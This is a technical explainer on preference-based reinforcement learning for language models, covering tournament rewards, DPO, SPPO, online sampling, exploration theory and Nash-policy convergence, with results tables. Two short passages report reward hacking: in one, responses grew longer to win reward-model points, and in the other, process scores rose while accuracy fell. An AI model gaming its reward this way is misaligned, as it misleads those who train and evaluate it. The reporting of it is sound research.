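| B | 0.36 | −0.54 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.35 | −0.58 | −0.45 |
| D | 0.34 | −0.62 | −1.34 |

Using win rates singles out A and treats the other responses almost alike. Using ranks makes B more likely and D much less likely, even though a few noisy verdicts could have swapped B and D. However, ranks limit the effect of any one extreme score.

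A knockout also ranks responses whose preferences form a cycle. In an evenly matched cycle, all three responses have the same win rate, but the draw determines which one finishes first. Such cycles may be rare among reliable verdicts. Zarei and colleagues examined sets of three summaries in which the judge's choice for each pair stayed the same when the order was swapped, and at most 1.7% of these sets formed a cycle. But in the worst cases, fewer than a quarter of the sets met that condition. Judging each pair in only one order can also create false cycles. For example, a judge that always picked the first response would produce a cycle if it saw the pairs as A–B, B–C and C–A.

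### Same judge, different comparisons

*ArenaRL* tested five schemes with the same judge, starting model and group size of eight. The Open-Travel win rate was 27.8% with the seeding comparisons alone, 32.5% with the seeded knockout and 32.9% with all pairs. A double-elimination tournament with random seeding used as many comparisons as the seeded knockout but reached only 30.2%. The seeded knockout thus did nearly as well on average as all pairs with half the comparisons, although results on individual tasks differed by several points in both directions. *ArenaRL* also converts all-pairs results to ranks, so this test does not show whether win rates would be a better reward.

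Yang and colleagues did use win rates. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write research reports, with eight responses per prompt, and compared tournaments with an all-pairs reward from the same judge. The table gives scores for heats of two on Deep Research Bench, a set of long research tasks. The scores in the last column come from a judge that was not used in training.

| Reward | Calls per prompt | After first epoch | After second epoch | First epoch, new judge |
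|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 28 | 46.25 | 50.57 | 35.50 |
| 1 tournament | 7 | 42.40 | 50.20 | 38.64 |
| 2 tournaments | 14 | 51.01 | 52.96 | 42.02 |
| 3 tournaments | 21 | 52.28 | 47.81 | 38.71 |
| 4 tournaments | 28 | 46.33 | 55.04 | 43.06 |

The paper's headline gain of 4.52 points overstates the case for tournaments. It is the difference between the best tournament setting after the second epoch (55.09, with heats of four) and all pairs, but the strongest baseline at that stage was a method using absolute scores, at 50.71. Each result also comes from one training run, and the best number of tournaments changes from column to column. Averaged over all ten tournament settings Yang and colleagues tried, the lead over all pairs is about 0.9 points after the first epoch and 1.2 after the second. Tournaments have a clearer advantage with the new judge, but on a medical benchmark the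 all-pairs reward scored 51.69 and the four tournament settings in the table ranged from 51.05 to 52.54.

Tournaments' better results are surprising, since comparing all pairs gathers at least as much information about the group. One possible reason is that tournaments put more weight on the winner. With a consistent judge, a single knockout among eight responses gives the winner an advantage of about 2.0, while all-pairs win rates give it 1.5. Position bias may also contribute, because the tournaments reshuffle the responses while the all-pairs baseline judges each pair only once.

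An experiment on images suggests that the second order can matter more than covering every pair. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *One Worse Image Flips the Winner*, used one judge to pick the best of eight generated images and varied only the method of asking. A separate scoring model measured how much of the possible improvement each method captured:

| Method | Judge calls | Share of possible improvement |
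|---|---|---|
| Score each image alone | 8 | 43.1% |
| Knockout, one order | 7 | 48.7% |
| All pairs, one order | 28 | 47.7% |
| All pairs, both orders, counting verdicts | 56 | 56.1% |
| All pairs, both orders, adding log-odds | 56 | 64.2% |

Increasing the number of calls from 7 to 28 without changing the order gained nothing, while adding the second order gained at least 8 points. The last method also uses a different rule for picking the winner, so log-odds may not explain its whole lead. When used as a GRPO reward, its two-order comparisons also trained a better image generator than one-order comparisons did. Chang and colleagues found that when the judge sees more than two images at once, adding a clearly worse image can change which of the others wins. The same may happen when text responses are compared in heats of four.

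Using fewer comparisons per response also allows larger groups. A seeded knockout among 16 responses takes 30 comparisons, about the same as comparing all pairs among 8. *ArenaRL* reports 41.8% on Open-Travel with the knockout among 16 and 32.9% with all pairs among 8, although the larger group also required the policy to generate twice as many responses. GRPO with absolute scores reached 16.4%, but its judge was given only the final answers, while ArenaRL's judge was also given the reasoning and tool calls.

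## How does it differ from DPO and from training on checkable answers?

General preference RL learns from pairwise comparisons, as DPO does, but DPO uses a fixed set of comparisons and the Bradley-Terry formula. General preference RL also samples new responses throughout training, as RLVR does, but in RLVR a program supplies the reward.

### From the RLHF objective to DPO's loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the ordinary RLHF objective for a reward r:

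J(π) = Σ π(y) × r(y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Now define a policy π* that reweights the reference model by the exponential of the reward:

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting π* into the objective gives J(π) = β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is largest when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy.

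Nobody can compute π* directly, because Z is a sum over every possible response. DPO avoids the problem by solving the formula for the reward:

r(y) = β log [ π*(y) / π₀(y) ] + β log Z

Z is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. Nothing so far assumes anything about preferences. Bradley-Terry enters at the next step, which equates the probability that y⁺ beats y⁻ with σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)). Replacing the rewards by their formula, and π* by the policy π in training, gives a loss for each stored pair in which y⁺ won:

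loss = −log σ( β log [ π(y⁺) / π₀(y⁺) ] − β log [ π(y⁻) / π₀(y⁻) ] )

The quantity β log [π(y) / π₀(y)] acts as an implicit reward, so the language model serves as its own reward model. Each update makes the winner more likely and the loser less likely, with a weight of β × σ(implicit reward of the loser − implicit reward of the winner). At the start, all implicit rewards are zero, so every pair has a weight of β/2. The weight later shrinks for pairs the model orders correctly and grows for pairs it orders incorrectly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

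The Bradley-Terry step ties DPO to a single score per response. Without it, the reward could be a win rate against a fixed opponent, and the formula for π* would still hold. But one comparison of y⁺ with y⁻ is not enough to determine the difference between their win rates, which depends on how each does against other responses. Bradley-Terry makes a single comparison sufficient by assuming that each response has the same score in every comparison.

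Cyclic preferences violate that assumption. DPO's implicit rewards then depend on the mix of responses in the data, as a reward model's scores do. If the data has equal numbers of comparisons for each pair in the three-person cycle, DPO keeps the relative probabilities of A, B and C the same as in the reference model.

### What a fixed dataset cannot correct

For each pair of responses in the dataset, DPO's loss depends on the policy only through the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's. Suppose the reference model gives the winner a probability of 10%, the loser 10% and all other responses 80%. Training might lower the winner to 5% and the loser to 0.05%. With β = 0.1, the loss on this pair falls from 0.69 to 0.49, because the winner is now 100 times as likely as the loser. But the policy now gives about 95% of its probability to responses that nobody compared.

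Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, cite evidence of a similar pattern in practice, in which DPO lowered the probability of losing responses but barely changed that of winning ones. Other responses gain the lost probability, and they may be good or bad. The stored comparisons influence these responses because a neural network generalises from similar text, but they can't show where that generalisation goes wrong. An online method would soon sample these responses, have a judge compare them, and lower their probability again if they lost.

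The mismatch can exist before training begins. Rafailov and colleagues recommend sampling the pairs from the reference model, but people often train on public datasets of other models' responses. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) found, on 2,000 prompts from one such dataset, UltraFeedback, that every starting policy it tested tended to give its own samples a higher probability than the dataset's responses. When the original sampling model is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune the reference model on the winning responses to reduce the mismatch.

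New samples can help even if nobody labels them. The KL penalty in the original objective covers every response, but DPO's loss is computed only on stored pairs. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) describes a 2024 method, HyPO, that keeps the offline comparisons and estimates the KL penalty from unlabelled samples of the current policy. In the example above, those samples would mostly be the uncompared responses, and the penalty would discourage the shift towards them even if they were better than the winner, which only a new comparison could show.

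### Methods that sample once per round

Iterative methods repeat offline training with new data. In iterative DPO, the policy generates responses to a set of prompts, a judge or reward model picks winners and losers, and the policy trains on those pairs before generating the next set. This keeps the training data closer to the current policy's output, but the loss still contains the Bradley-Terry formula.

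SPPO also works in rounds, but without that formula. Its ideal update multiplies each response's probability by a factor that grows with its win rate against the current policy π_t:

π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y) × exp( η × w(y) ) / Z

Here w(y) is the win rate and η sets the size of the step. Z again makes the probabilities add up to 1, and SPPO replaces log Z with the constant η/2. Each round then has three stages:

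1. Sample K responses to each prompt from π_t.
2. Estimate each response's win rate ŵ by comparing it with the K samples.
3. Train π to minimise the average of ( log [π(y) / π_t(y)] − η × (ŵ − ½) )².

A response that wins half the time has a target of zero, so its probability should stay the same. With η = 5, a response that wins 70% of the time should become 2.7 times as likely, and one that wins 30% of the time should become 2.7 times less likely. DPO fits only the gap between two responses, while SPPO has a separate target for each. In the earlier example, where the winner's probability fell from 10% to 5%, SPPO's loss would push that probability back up.

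Wu and colleagues describe SPPO as a "semi-online" policy gradient method, because it maximises the same win rate but draws its samples at the start of each round. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on 60,000 prompts, using comparisons from a preference model with only 0.4 billion parameters. This raised Mistral's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 by more than 11 points, to 28.53%. Models trained with iterative DPO or IPO, using the same preference model, tended to score lower on other benchmarks as training went on, while those trained with SPPO did not.

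GPO has the same structure but uses average log-odds instead of win rates. Umer and colleagues call GPO "offline and iterative" because the policy trains to convergence on each batch before sampling again.

DPO itself changes character when the sampling becomes fully online. Suppose a trainer draws two responses at random from the current policy, has a judge compare them, and uses a copy of the current policy as the reference model. All implicit rewards are then zero, every pair has the same weight, and DPO's average update is

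2β × average over y from π of [ (w_π(y) − ½) × ∇ log π(y) ]

Apart from the constant, this is the self-play gradient of general preference RL, even if the preferences are cyclic. The Bradley-Terry assumption affects the update only once the policy has moved away from the reference model. The practical contrast with DPO therefore comes from DPO's fixed data and fixed reference model at least as much as from its loss. However, copying the current policy at every step leaves nothing to keep the policy near the original model.

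### How much fresh samples help

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of sampling by varying how often the generating model was updated. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and copied the latest weights to the generating model every s steps. In offline training they never updated it, and in online training they updated it at every step.

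For mathematics, a program checked the answers, and each pair consisted of a randomly chosen correct response and an incorrect one. For open-ended requests, a scalar reward model scored the responses, and each pair consisted of the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and scores on two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2.0 (adjusted for length, with GPT-4 as judge) and Arena-Hard (with GPT-4o as judge).

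| Training | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, new weights every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| Online GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO achieved about half of online DPO's improvement on each benchmark. The offline pairs came from the starting model and were labelled by the same checker or reward model that online DPO used, so neither unfamiliar text nor a weaker judge explains the gap. Sampling new responses during training mattered more than the choice between DPO and GRPO, neither of which was consistently better.

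Updating the generating model every ten steps worked nearly as well as updating it every step on two of the benchmarks, but lost a third of the improvement on Arena-Hard. Updating every five steps brought that score back to 49.8. Waiting 100 steps between updates did not hurt performance on mathematics, but was too unstable for open-ended requests. Longer intervals make generation easier to run in parallel. One pass over the prompts took 32 steps, so the results do not show that sampling once per pass, as iterative methods usually do, would match online training on open-ended requests.

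The chat results may also include some reward hacking. Responses grew longer during online and semi-online training because the reward model gave longer responses higher scores. Lanchantin and colleagues used length-adjusted reward to choose among saved versions of each model, and AlpacaEval also adjusts for length, but neither correction is perfect. The experiment is strong evidence for training on fresh samples. More importantly for general preference RL, though, all the feedback came from a checker or a scalar reward model, so the experiment didn't test preferences that no score can explain.

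### Fresh samples and deliberate exploration

Online RL samples from the current policy, so it mostly produces responses that the policy already favours, which limits the "continuous online exploration" that Umer and colleagues credit it with. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) points out that online preference methods cannot, on their own, find good responses that the policy rarely produces. With groups of eight and three passes over the prompts, training draws 24 responses to each prompt. A response with a 1% probability would appear at least once for about 21% of prompts, and one with a 0.1% probability for about 2%. Training can also make sampling less varied. In Lanchantin and colleagues' online mathematics runs, the policy's next-token choices became much less random.

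Deliberate exploration means choosing responses because comparing them would be informative, even if they seem unlikely to win. Two recent theoretical papers seem to reach opposite conclusions about whether general preference methods need it.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, argue that they do not. Their algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Sample one response from the current policy and one from the reference model.
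2. Observe which response the judge prefers.
3. Fit a preference model to all the comparisons so far.
4. Adopt the exact Nash policy for the fitted preferences, with the KL penalty included.

The method is called greedy because step 4 uses the fitted model as is, with no bonus for uncertain responses. Regret is the sum, over T rounds, of how far each round's policy falls short of the true Nash policy when it faces its strongest opponent. It grows only in proportion to log T, whereas the earlier analysis by Ye and colleagues implied growth in proportion to √T.

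The KL penalty makes this possible. Because win rates lie between 0 and 1, the penalty keeps the Nash policy from making any response more than e^(1/β) times as likely as the reference model does. Any response the Nash policy can produce therefore has some probability under the reference model, and sampling from the reference model eventually covers those responses. But the regret bound also grows by a factor of e^(1/β).

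*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) focuses on that factor in Iterative Nash Preference Optimization (INPO), which samples pairs from the current policy each round and trains on them with a squared loss. The paper constructs a case in which INPO, with high probability, stays far from the Nash policy until the number of samples approaches a multiple of e^(1/(4β)). The table shows how quickly both factors grow as the KL penalty weakens.

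| β | Factor in the greedy guarantee, e^(1/β) | Factor in INPO's worst case, e^(1/(4β)) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 12 |
| 0.01 | 3 × 10⁴³ | 7 × 10¹⁰ |
| 0.0025 | 5 × 10¹⁷³ | 3 × 10⁴³ |

The two results are compatible. The greedy guarantee describes how regret grows with the number of rounds when β is fixed, while the INPO result describes what happens as β shrinks. They also concern different algorithms. INPO never fits a preference model or solves for that model's Nash policy, so its failure does not prove that the greedy algorithm would fail in the same case. An exponential factor in an upper bound also does not prove that greedy sampling needs that many comparisons.

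Both proofs rest on idealised assumptions. Wu and colleagues assume a finite set of candidate preference models that includes the true one, and an exact Nash policy at every round. Their simulation had only six possible responses and β = 1, which makes the troublesome factor only 2.7. Greedy sampling still accumulated slightly more regret than methods that explore deliberately. Nan and colleagues assume a finite set of policies that includes the reference model, the Nash policy, and the ideal next step from any policy not already close to the Nash policy.

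Their own algorithm, Exploratory Nash Preference Optimization (ENPO), removes the exponential factor with two additions. The first is a term that keeps each new policy close to the last, and the second is an explorer, a separate policy that generates opponents for the comparisons. ENPO chooses the explorer to produce responses on which the current policy could differ most from some alternative that the data have not ruled out. Regret then grows in proportion to √T, but the number of comparisons needed per round grows roughly with the cube of the round number, which would be impractical for a language model.

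DENPO, a version that needs less compute, approximates the explorer. Nan and colleagues compared DENPO with INPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using three rounds of 20,000 prompts and three training runs per setting. The table shows average win rates in percent, with GPT-4o-mini as judge.

| Step size | AlpacaEval 2.0, INPO | AlpacaEval 2.0, DENPO | Arena-Hard, INPO | Arena-Hard, DENPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
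| Default | 53.7 | 52.0 | 50.8 | 50.7 |
| 2 times default | 52.1 | 52.6 | 48.6 | 53.1 |
| 4 times default | 46.3 | 57.6 | 38.7 | 51.4 |
| 8 times default | 30.2 | 58.3 | 17.7 | 55.1 |

DENPO had no advantage at the default step size. At larger step sizes, INPO got worse and DENPO improved, so DENPO's best setting beat INPO's best by more than four points on both benchmarks. Better stability would explain this pattern at least as well as better exploration, and the experiment does not separate the effects of DENPO's two additions. The runs with the two largest step sizes also used a smaller β. XPO, an online version of DPO with its own exploration term, reached 47.1% on AlpacaEval, well below INPO at its default setting.

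The default setting used β = 0.0025, which makes both factors in the earlier table extremely large. INPO still raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 34.8% to 53.7%. Real training is evidently far from the constructed worst case, and the greedy guarantee is too weak at this β to explain the improvement. The feedback came from a scalar reward model, so the test did not involve cyclic preferences, where finding an informative opponent might matter more.

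### A pass/fail check is a special case

A program that marks answers right or wrong can also serve as a judge of pairs. Let a correct response beat an incorrect one with certainty, and count two correct or two incorrect responses as a tie, worth half a win to each. If a share p of the group is correct, the win rates against the group are

correct: (1 − p) × 1 + p × ½ = 1 − p/2
incorrect: (1 − p) × ½ + p × 0 = (1 − p)/2

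Subtracting ½ leaves (1 − p)/2 for a correct response and −p/2 for an incorrect one. The usual pass/fail reward is 1 or 0 with a mean of p, so its centred values are 1 − p and −p, twice as large. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes this factor of two. Leaving out each response's comparison with itself also changes the scale, but the same division removes that change. With two correct responses in a group of eight, the correct responses get an advantage of 1.73 and the incorrect ones −0.58 under either reward.

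RLVR with GRPO is therefore general preference RL with a particularly simple judge. Its comparisons can never form a cycle, and a correct response's win rate against any opponent is higher than an incorrect one's by ½. Making more comparisons adds no information, because the correctness of each response already determines the result of every pair. In line with this, Lanchantin and colleagues found no substantial benefit from averaging DPO's loss over every correct–incorrect pair in a group instead of using one pair.

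### What a checker provides that a judge does not

A checker tests each response against an absolute standard, while comparisons only show which responses are better than others. If all eight responses in a group are wrong, GRPO with a checker reinforces none of them. A judge comparing the same eight will usually prefer some to others, and GRPO will then make the preferred ones more likely, even though they are wrong.

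A checker is also harder to mislead than a judge. If a judge picks the correct response over an incorrect one only 75% of the time, with random errors, the centred win rates are half as large on average. The update still points in the right direction but needs more samples to average out the noise. Systematic errors are worse because more samples reinforce them, as when the judge tends to prefer long wrong answers to short right ones.

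Programs that check answers can also make mistakes. Exact matching would have marked some correct responses wrong, so Lanchantin and colleagues used software that recognises equivalent forms of an answer, such as 2/4 and 1/2. They also removed multiple-choice questions, which a policy can guess without useful reasoning, and proof problems, which answer matching cannot easily check. A pass/fail check of the final answer gives the same reward to a sound argument and to a flawed one that happens to reach the right answer. Most open-ended requests have no final answer to check.

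Training with one kind of feedback did not reliably improve performance on tasks that use the other. In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, online DPO on chat prompts alone lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on mathematics alone raised the Arena-Hard score only from 27.8 to 34.9. Mixing both kinds of prompt in each batch, with a checker scoring mathematics and a reward model scoring chat, produced 57.3% on MATH-500 and 57.1 on Arena-Hard. The mixture nearly matched mathematics-only training on MATH-500 and beat chat-only training's score of 50.4 on Arena-Hard.

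### Putting correctness before preference

Both kinds of feedback can also apply to the same response. Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues (2026), in *G3PO*, rank the responses in each group by correctness and use a process reward model to order those with the same result. A process reward model scores the intermediate steps of an answer, usually after training on human preferences. The response ranked ρ in a group of G receives the advantage

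A = 2 − 4 × (ρ − 1) / (G − 1)

and tied responses share their average rank. This is four times the centred win rate under a judge that prefers correct answers and, among equals, the higher process score. G3PO thus fits the general scheme, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Its preferences always form a consistent ranking, however, so it does not test cyclic ones.

Every correct response ranks above every incorrect one, but training can still reinforce some incorrect responses. If one of eight responses is correct, it gets an advantage of 2, and the three best-scored incorrect responses get 1.43, 0.86 and 0.29. With the pass/fail reward alone, all seven incorrect responses would get −0.38. If none is correct, the process reward model determines the whole update.

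Pronesti and colleagues trained models of 7 billion parameters with eight responses per question. The table gives average accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Reward | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Correctness only, GRPO | 37.4 |
| Process score only, ranked | 37.1 |
| Equal weights, GRPO | 37.5 |
| 80% correctness, 20% process score, GRPO | 39.5 |
| Correctness first, then process score (G3PO) | 42.1 |

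G3PO also beat GRPO rewarded for correctness alone on multiple-choice medical questions (65.2% against 62.7%) and on judging the risk of bias in clinical trials (59.5% against 57.7%), though a model trained with programs that check each reasoning step scored 60.8% on the bias task. On open-ended medical questions, where another model graded the answers against lists of criteria, G3PO scored 48.1% and GRPO 45.4%.

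Pronesti and colleagues attribute the gain to the strict priority of correctness, but their own ablation casts doubt on this. If process scores run from 0 to 1, a weighted sum with 80% of the weight on correctness puts every correct response above every incorrect one and orders the responses within each set by the same process scores. It should therefore rank each group exactly as G3PO does. The 2.6-point difference between the two methods would then come from using evenly spaced ranks instead of normalised scores, or from chance, since each mathematics result comes from a single random seed.

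Pronesti and colleagues trained on MATH, a dataset of competition problems, for the standard period and for three times as long, to see what happens when the policy has more time to exploit the process reward model. They compared G3PO with GRPO on the sum of the two rewards.

| Method | Training length | Accuracy (%) | Average process score | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, summed rewards | Standard | 76.4 | 0.65 | 410 |
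| GRPO, summed rewards | Triple | 74.8 | 0.91 | 981 |
| G3PO | Standard | 78.1 | 0.64 | 395 |
| G3PO | Triple | 77.6 | 0.77 | 740 |

Both methods led to reward hacking. Process scores rose and responses grew much longer, while accuracy fell by 0.5 points under G3PO and 1.6 points under GRPO. Giving correctness priority limits the damage because a high process score cannot lift a wrong answer above a right one. But it also means that a correct response the checker wrongly rejects ranks below every response it accepts, however good its reasoning. Pronesti and colleagues did not extend a run on correctness alone, so it is unclear whether the process reward model still improved accuracy by the end of the longer training.

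## Where does training lead when preferences are cyclic?

When preferences form a cycle, the goal of general preference RL is a Nash policy, which no other policy beats more than half the time. Such a policy always exists, but under the simplest training updates, the trained policy circles it without converging.

### A policy that no other beats

A Nash policy solves

max over π of [ min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′) ]

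The inner minimum is π's win rate against its strongest opponent. It cannot exceed ½, because an opponent can copy π. John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem guarantees that some policy reaches ½.

In the earlier cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 80% of the time. A policy that always gives A loses 80% of the time to one that always gives C, and always giving B or always giving C has the same weakness. Against an equal mixture of the three, each response wins half the time, so no opponent has an advantage. The Nash policy therefore has to randomise, even though the preferences are fully known.

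When three responses form a cycle with uneven winning margins, the Nash policy gives each response a probability proportional to the margin between the other two. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, while B beats C and C beats A only 60% of the time. The Nash policy outputs C two-thirds of the time and A and B one-sixth of the time each. C is the most frequent because outputting A or B more often would expose the policy to a heavier loss.

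The same idea has several names. In game theory, the policy is one player's half of a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only their own. Ye and colleagues also list the terms "minimax winner" and "von Neumann winner". Social choice theorists, who study voting rules, call it a maximal lottery, where a lottery is a probability distribution over the options. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (Cai and Zheng, 2026) traces that idea to work by Germain Kreweras in 1965 and Peter Fishburn in 1984.

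### What the KL penalty changes

In practice, both players usually pay for moving away from the reference model π₀:

J(π, π′) = P(π ≻ π′) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀) + β × KL(π′ ‖ π₀)

Munos and colleagues prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium, though it can have many without the penalty. For example, if two responses tie with each other and beat everything else, any mixture of the two is a Nash policy.

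The regularised equilibrium π* satisfies the formula for the best policy against a fixed opponent, with π* as its own opponent:

π*(y) is proportional to π₀(y) × exp( w(y) / β ), where w(y) is the win rate of y against π*

Every response that the reference model can produce therefore keeps some probability. However, other policies can now beat π* if the penalty is not counted. The table shows the equilibrium of the 80% cycle when the reference model produces A, B and C with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%.

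| β | Equilibrium (A / B / C, %) | Win rate of the strongest opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 / 26 / 11 | 61% |
| 0.1 | 51 / 19 / 30 | 59% |
| 0.01 | 35 / 31 / 34 | 51% |

With a strong penalty, the equilibrium policy behaves mostly like the reference model. Ye and colleagues justify the penalty by arguing that a learned preference model is accurate only for responses like those in its training data. A policy that beats every other policy according to an inaccurate preference model may not be useful.

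### The policy circles while its average settles

The simplest training rule is the multiplicative-weights update, which is also SPPO's ideal update. It multiplies the probability of each response y by exp(η × w_t(y)), where w_t(y) is its win rate against the current policy π_t and η is the step size, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Start the 80% cycle at 60% A, 30% B and 10% C, with η = 2 and no KL penalty. The win rates are 0.56, 0.35 and 0.59, so the first update multiplies the three probabilities by 3.06, 2.01 and 3.25. After rescaling, the policy gives A 66% of the time, B 22% and C 12%. Repeating the update produces the following, where the average includes the starting policy:

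| Updates | Current policy (A / B / C, %) | Strongest opponent wins | Average policy so far (A / B / C, %) | Strongest opponent wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 / 30 / 10 | 59% | 60 / 30 / 10 | 59% |
| 6 | 44 / 6 / 50 | 61% | 61 / 14 / 25 | 64% |
| 12 | 5 / 27 / 69 | 69% | 40 / 14 / 47 | 58% |
| 18 | 7 / 84 / 9 | 73% | 29 / 30 / 41 | 54% |
| 24 | 65 / 34 / 1 | 60% | 30 / 38 / 32 | 52% |

The policy moves from A to C, then to B, and back to A. After 24 updates, A is again about twice as likely as B, but C has fallen from 10% to 1%, so the policy is spiralling outwards. Meanwhile the average has come within five percentage points of the equal mixture.

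A short calculation explains the difference. Taking the ratio of the updates for A and B removes the rescaling, and adding up T updates gives

total change in log [ π(A) / π(B) ] = η × T × ( w̄(A) − w̄(B) )

where w̄ is the win rate against the average of those T policies. If the policy keeps returning to roughly the same place, the left side stays small while T grows, so the two average win rates must approach each other. The same holds for every pair, and in this cycle only the equal mixture gives all three responses the same win rate.

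The general result relies on regret, the gap between the reward a learner collected and what the best fixed choice would have earned. If each player's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, the average of their policies approaches a Nash equilibrium. With a suitable step size, the distance from equilibrium shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. Swamy and colleagues used this result for self-play. Because a preference game is symmetric, one policy can play against itself without a second network.

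### Why the last policy matters

A lab normally deploys the last model it trained. In the example, stopping after 18 updates would produce a model that gives B 84% of the time, and stopping after 24 would produce one that mostly gives A. Neither is close to the Nash policy. Comparing each checkpoint with the previous one would not reveal the problem, because each new policy beats its predecessor even as training cycles.

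Deploying the average would mean storing all 25 versions and choosing one at random for each prompt. Munos and colleagues point out that this takes too much memory for large language models. Averaging the networks' weights takes less memory, but it generally gives a different policy from averaging their outputs.

Researchers have therefore looked for algorithms with last-iterate convergence, meaning that the latest policy itself approaches the equilibrium. The comparison in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) lists SPPO's guarantee as covering only the average policy, although SPPO's users deploy the latest one.

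### Nash-MD: an opponent closer to the reference model

Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, is a form of mirror descent, a family of methods that includes the multiplicative-weights update. Each step pulls the policy towards the reference model before improving it:

1. Form a mixed opponent m by weighting the two policies' log-probabilities, so that m(y) is proportional to π_t(y)^(1 − ηβ) × π₀(y)^(ηβ).
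2. Find each response's win rate w_m(y) against that opponent.
3. Set π_{t+1}(y) in proportion to m(y) × exp(η × w_m(y)).

Suppose the reference model in the 80% cycle is the equal mixture. Nash-MD with β = 0.1 and η = 2 again starts at 60%, 30% and 10%, but after 24 updates all three probabilities are within one percentage point of one-third.

Training settles in this example mainly because of the pull towards the reference model. Self-play with the same penalty also settles, and it differs only in step 2, where it measures win rates against the current policy. With steps this large, both methods keep spiralling outwards near the equal mixture if β is below about 0.03, so a weaker penalty needs smaller steps.

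Nash-MD's theorem uses steps that shrink over time, η_t = 2 / (β(t + 2)), and gives

KL(π* ‖ π_T) ≤ 8 / ( β² × (T + 1) )

Nash-MD's last policy is guaranteed to converge to the regularised equilibrium. Self-play with a KL penalty also has a last-iterate guarantee, but how fast it converges depends on the smallest probability that the reference model gives to any response, which is tiny for text. Nash-MD's bound doesn't depend on that probability, but it depends heavily on β. Bringing the divergence from the equilibrium down to 0.01 takes up to 80,000 updates with β = 0.1 and up to 8 million with β = 0.01.

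Munos and colleagues also tested a neural version of Nash-MD on summarising Reddit posts. It uses an ordinary policy gradient and draws the opponent's response from a mixture of the current policy and the reference model. PaLM 2 Large compared the summaries. With 12.5% of the weight on the reference model, Nash-MD beat pure self-play in 59% of comparisons, an RLHF baseline in 60%, and a policy trained only against the reference model in 84%.

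These results favour an opponent that is mostly the current policy, but they do not show that cycling was the reason. The researchers did not tune each method separately, and they say the experiment was not meant to show that one method is superior. A related algorithm used a moving average of past weights as the opponent. The average policy won 48% of comparisons against the last policy in one setting and 66% in another.

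### Optimistic updates

Another remedy keeps the original game but corrects the update. When a policy is circling, the latest win rates are already slightly out of date, so the optimistic multiplicative-weights update predicts the next ones by extending the recent trend. It replaces w_t in the exponent with 2w_t − w_{t−1}. In the 80% cycle, with a step size of 1, this makes the policy spiral inward instead of outward.

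Chen and colleagues prove that after an initial "burn-in" period, the distance to a Nash policy shrinks by at least a constant factor with each update. The policy converges to an equilibrium of the original game, without the bias that a KL penalty introduces. The theorem assumes exact win rates, a small enough step size, and a Nash policy that gives every possible response a nonzero probability.

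The last assumption is a serious obstacle for language models. A response that loses to every other response has zero probability in any Nash policy, so a single piece of gibberish that everyone rejects violates the assumption. Even when the assumption holds, the guaranteed speed depends on the cube of the smallest probability in the equilibrium. If the equilibrium spreads over 100 responses, the cube is at most one in a million.

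*From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier work found the last policy under optimistic updates can converge arbitrarily slowly. This is consistent with Chen and colleagues' result, because their convergence rate depends on the game.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on random games with 10 responses, and on games with 100 responses and a small neural network. It outperformed the alternatives in the neural tests, while the methods with a KL penalty stalled at a distance that depended on β. SPPO and two other methods that solve an inner optimisation problem in each round failed to converge with 10 inner steps. The researchers lacked the resources to test the method on a language model.

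### Making the average the last policy

Cai and colleagues take a more direct route, which works for any learning algorithm whose average converges. The algorithm runs in the background and proposes a policy each round, but the player actually uses the average of all its proposals so far. The algorithm still needs to know how its latest proposal would have fared. Since win rates are linear in the opponent's policy, a subtraction recovers this:

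win rates against the latest proposal = t × (win rates against the average of t) − (sum of the earlier win rates)

The last policy is then the running average by construction. Combined with optimistic updates, this gives a distance from equilibrium of order (log d) / T after T updates, where d is the number of possible responses. The logarithm matters a great deal for text, because with 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, d is 10^5000 but log d is only about 11,500. Guaranteeing a distance of 0.01 would still take several million updates, and the player has to compute a running average of policies, which is impractical for large networks.

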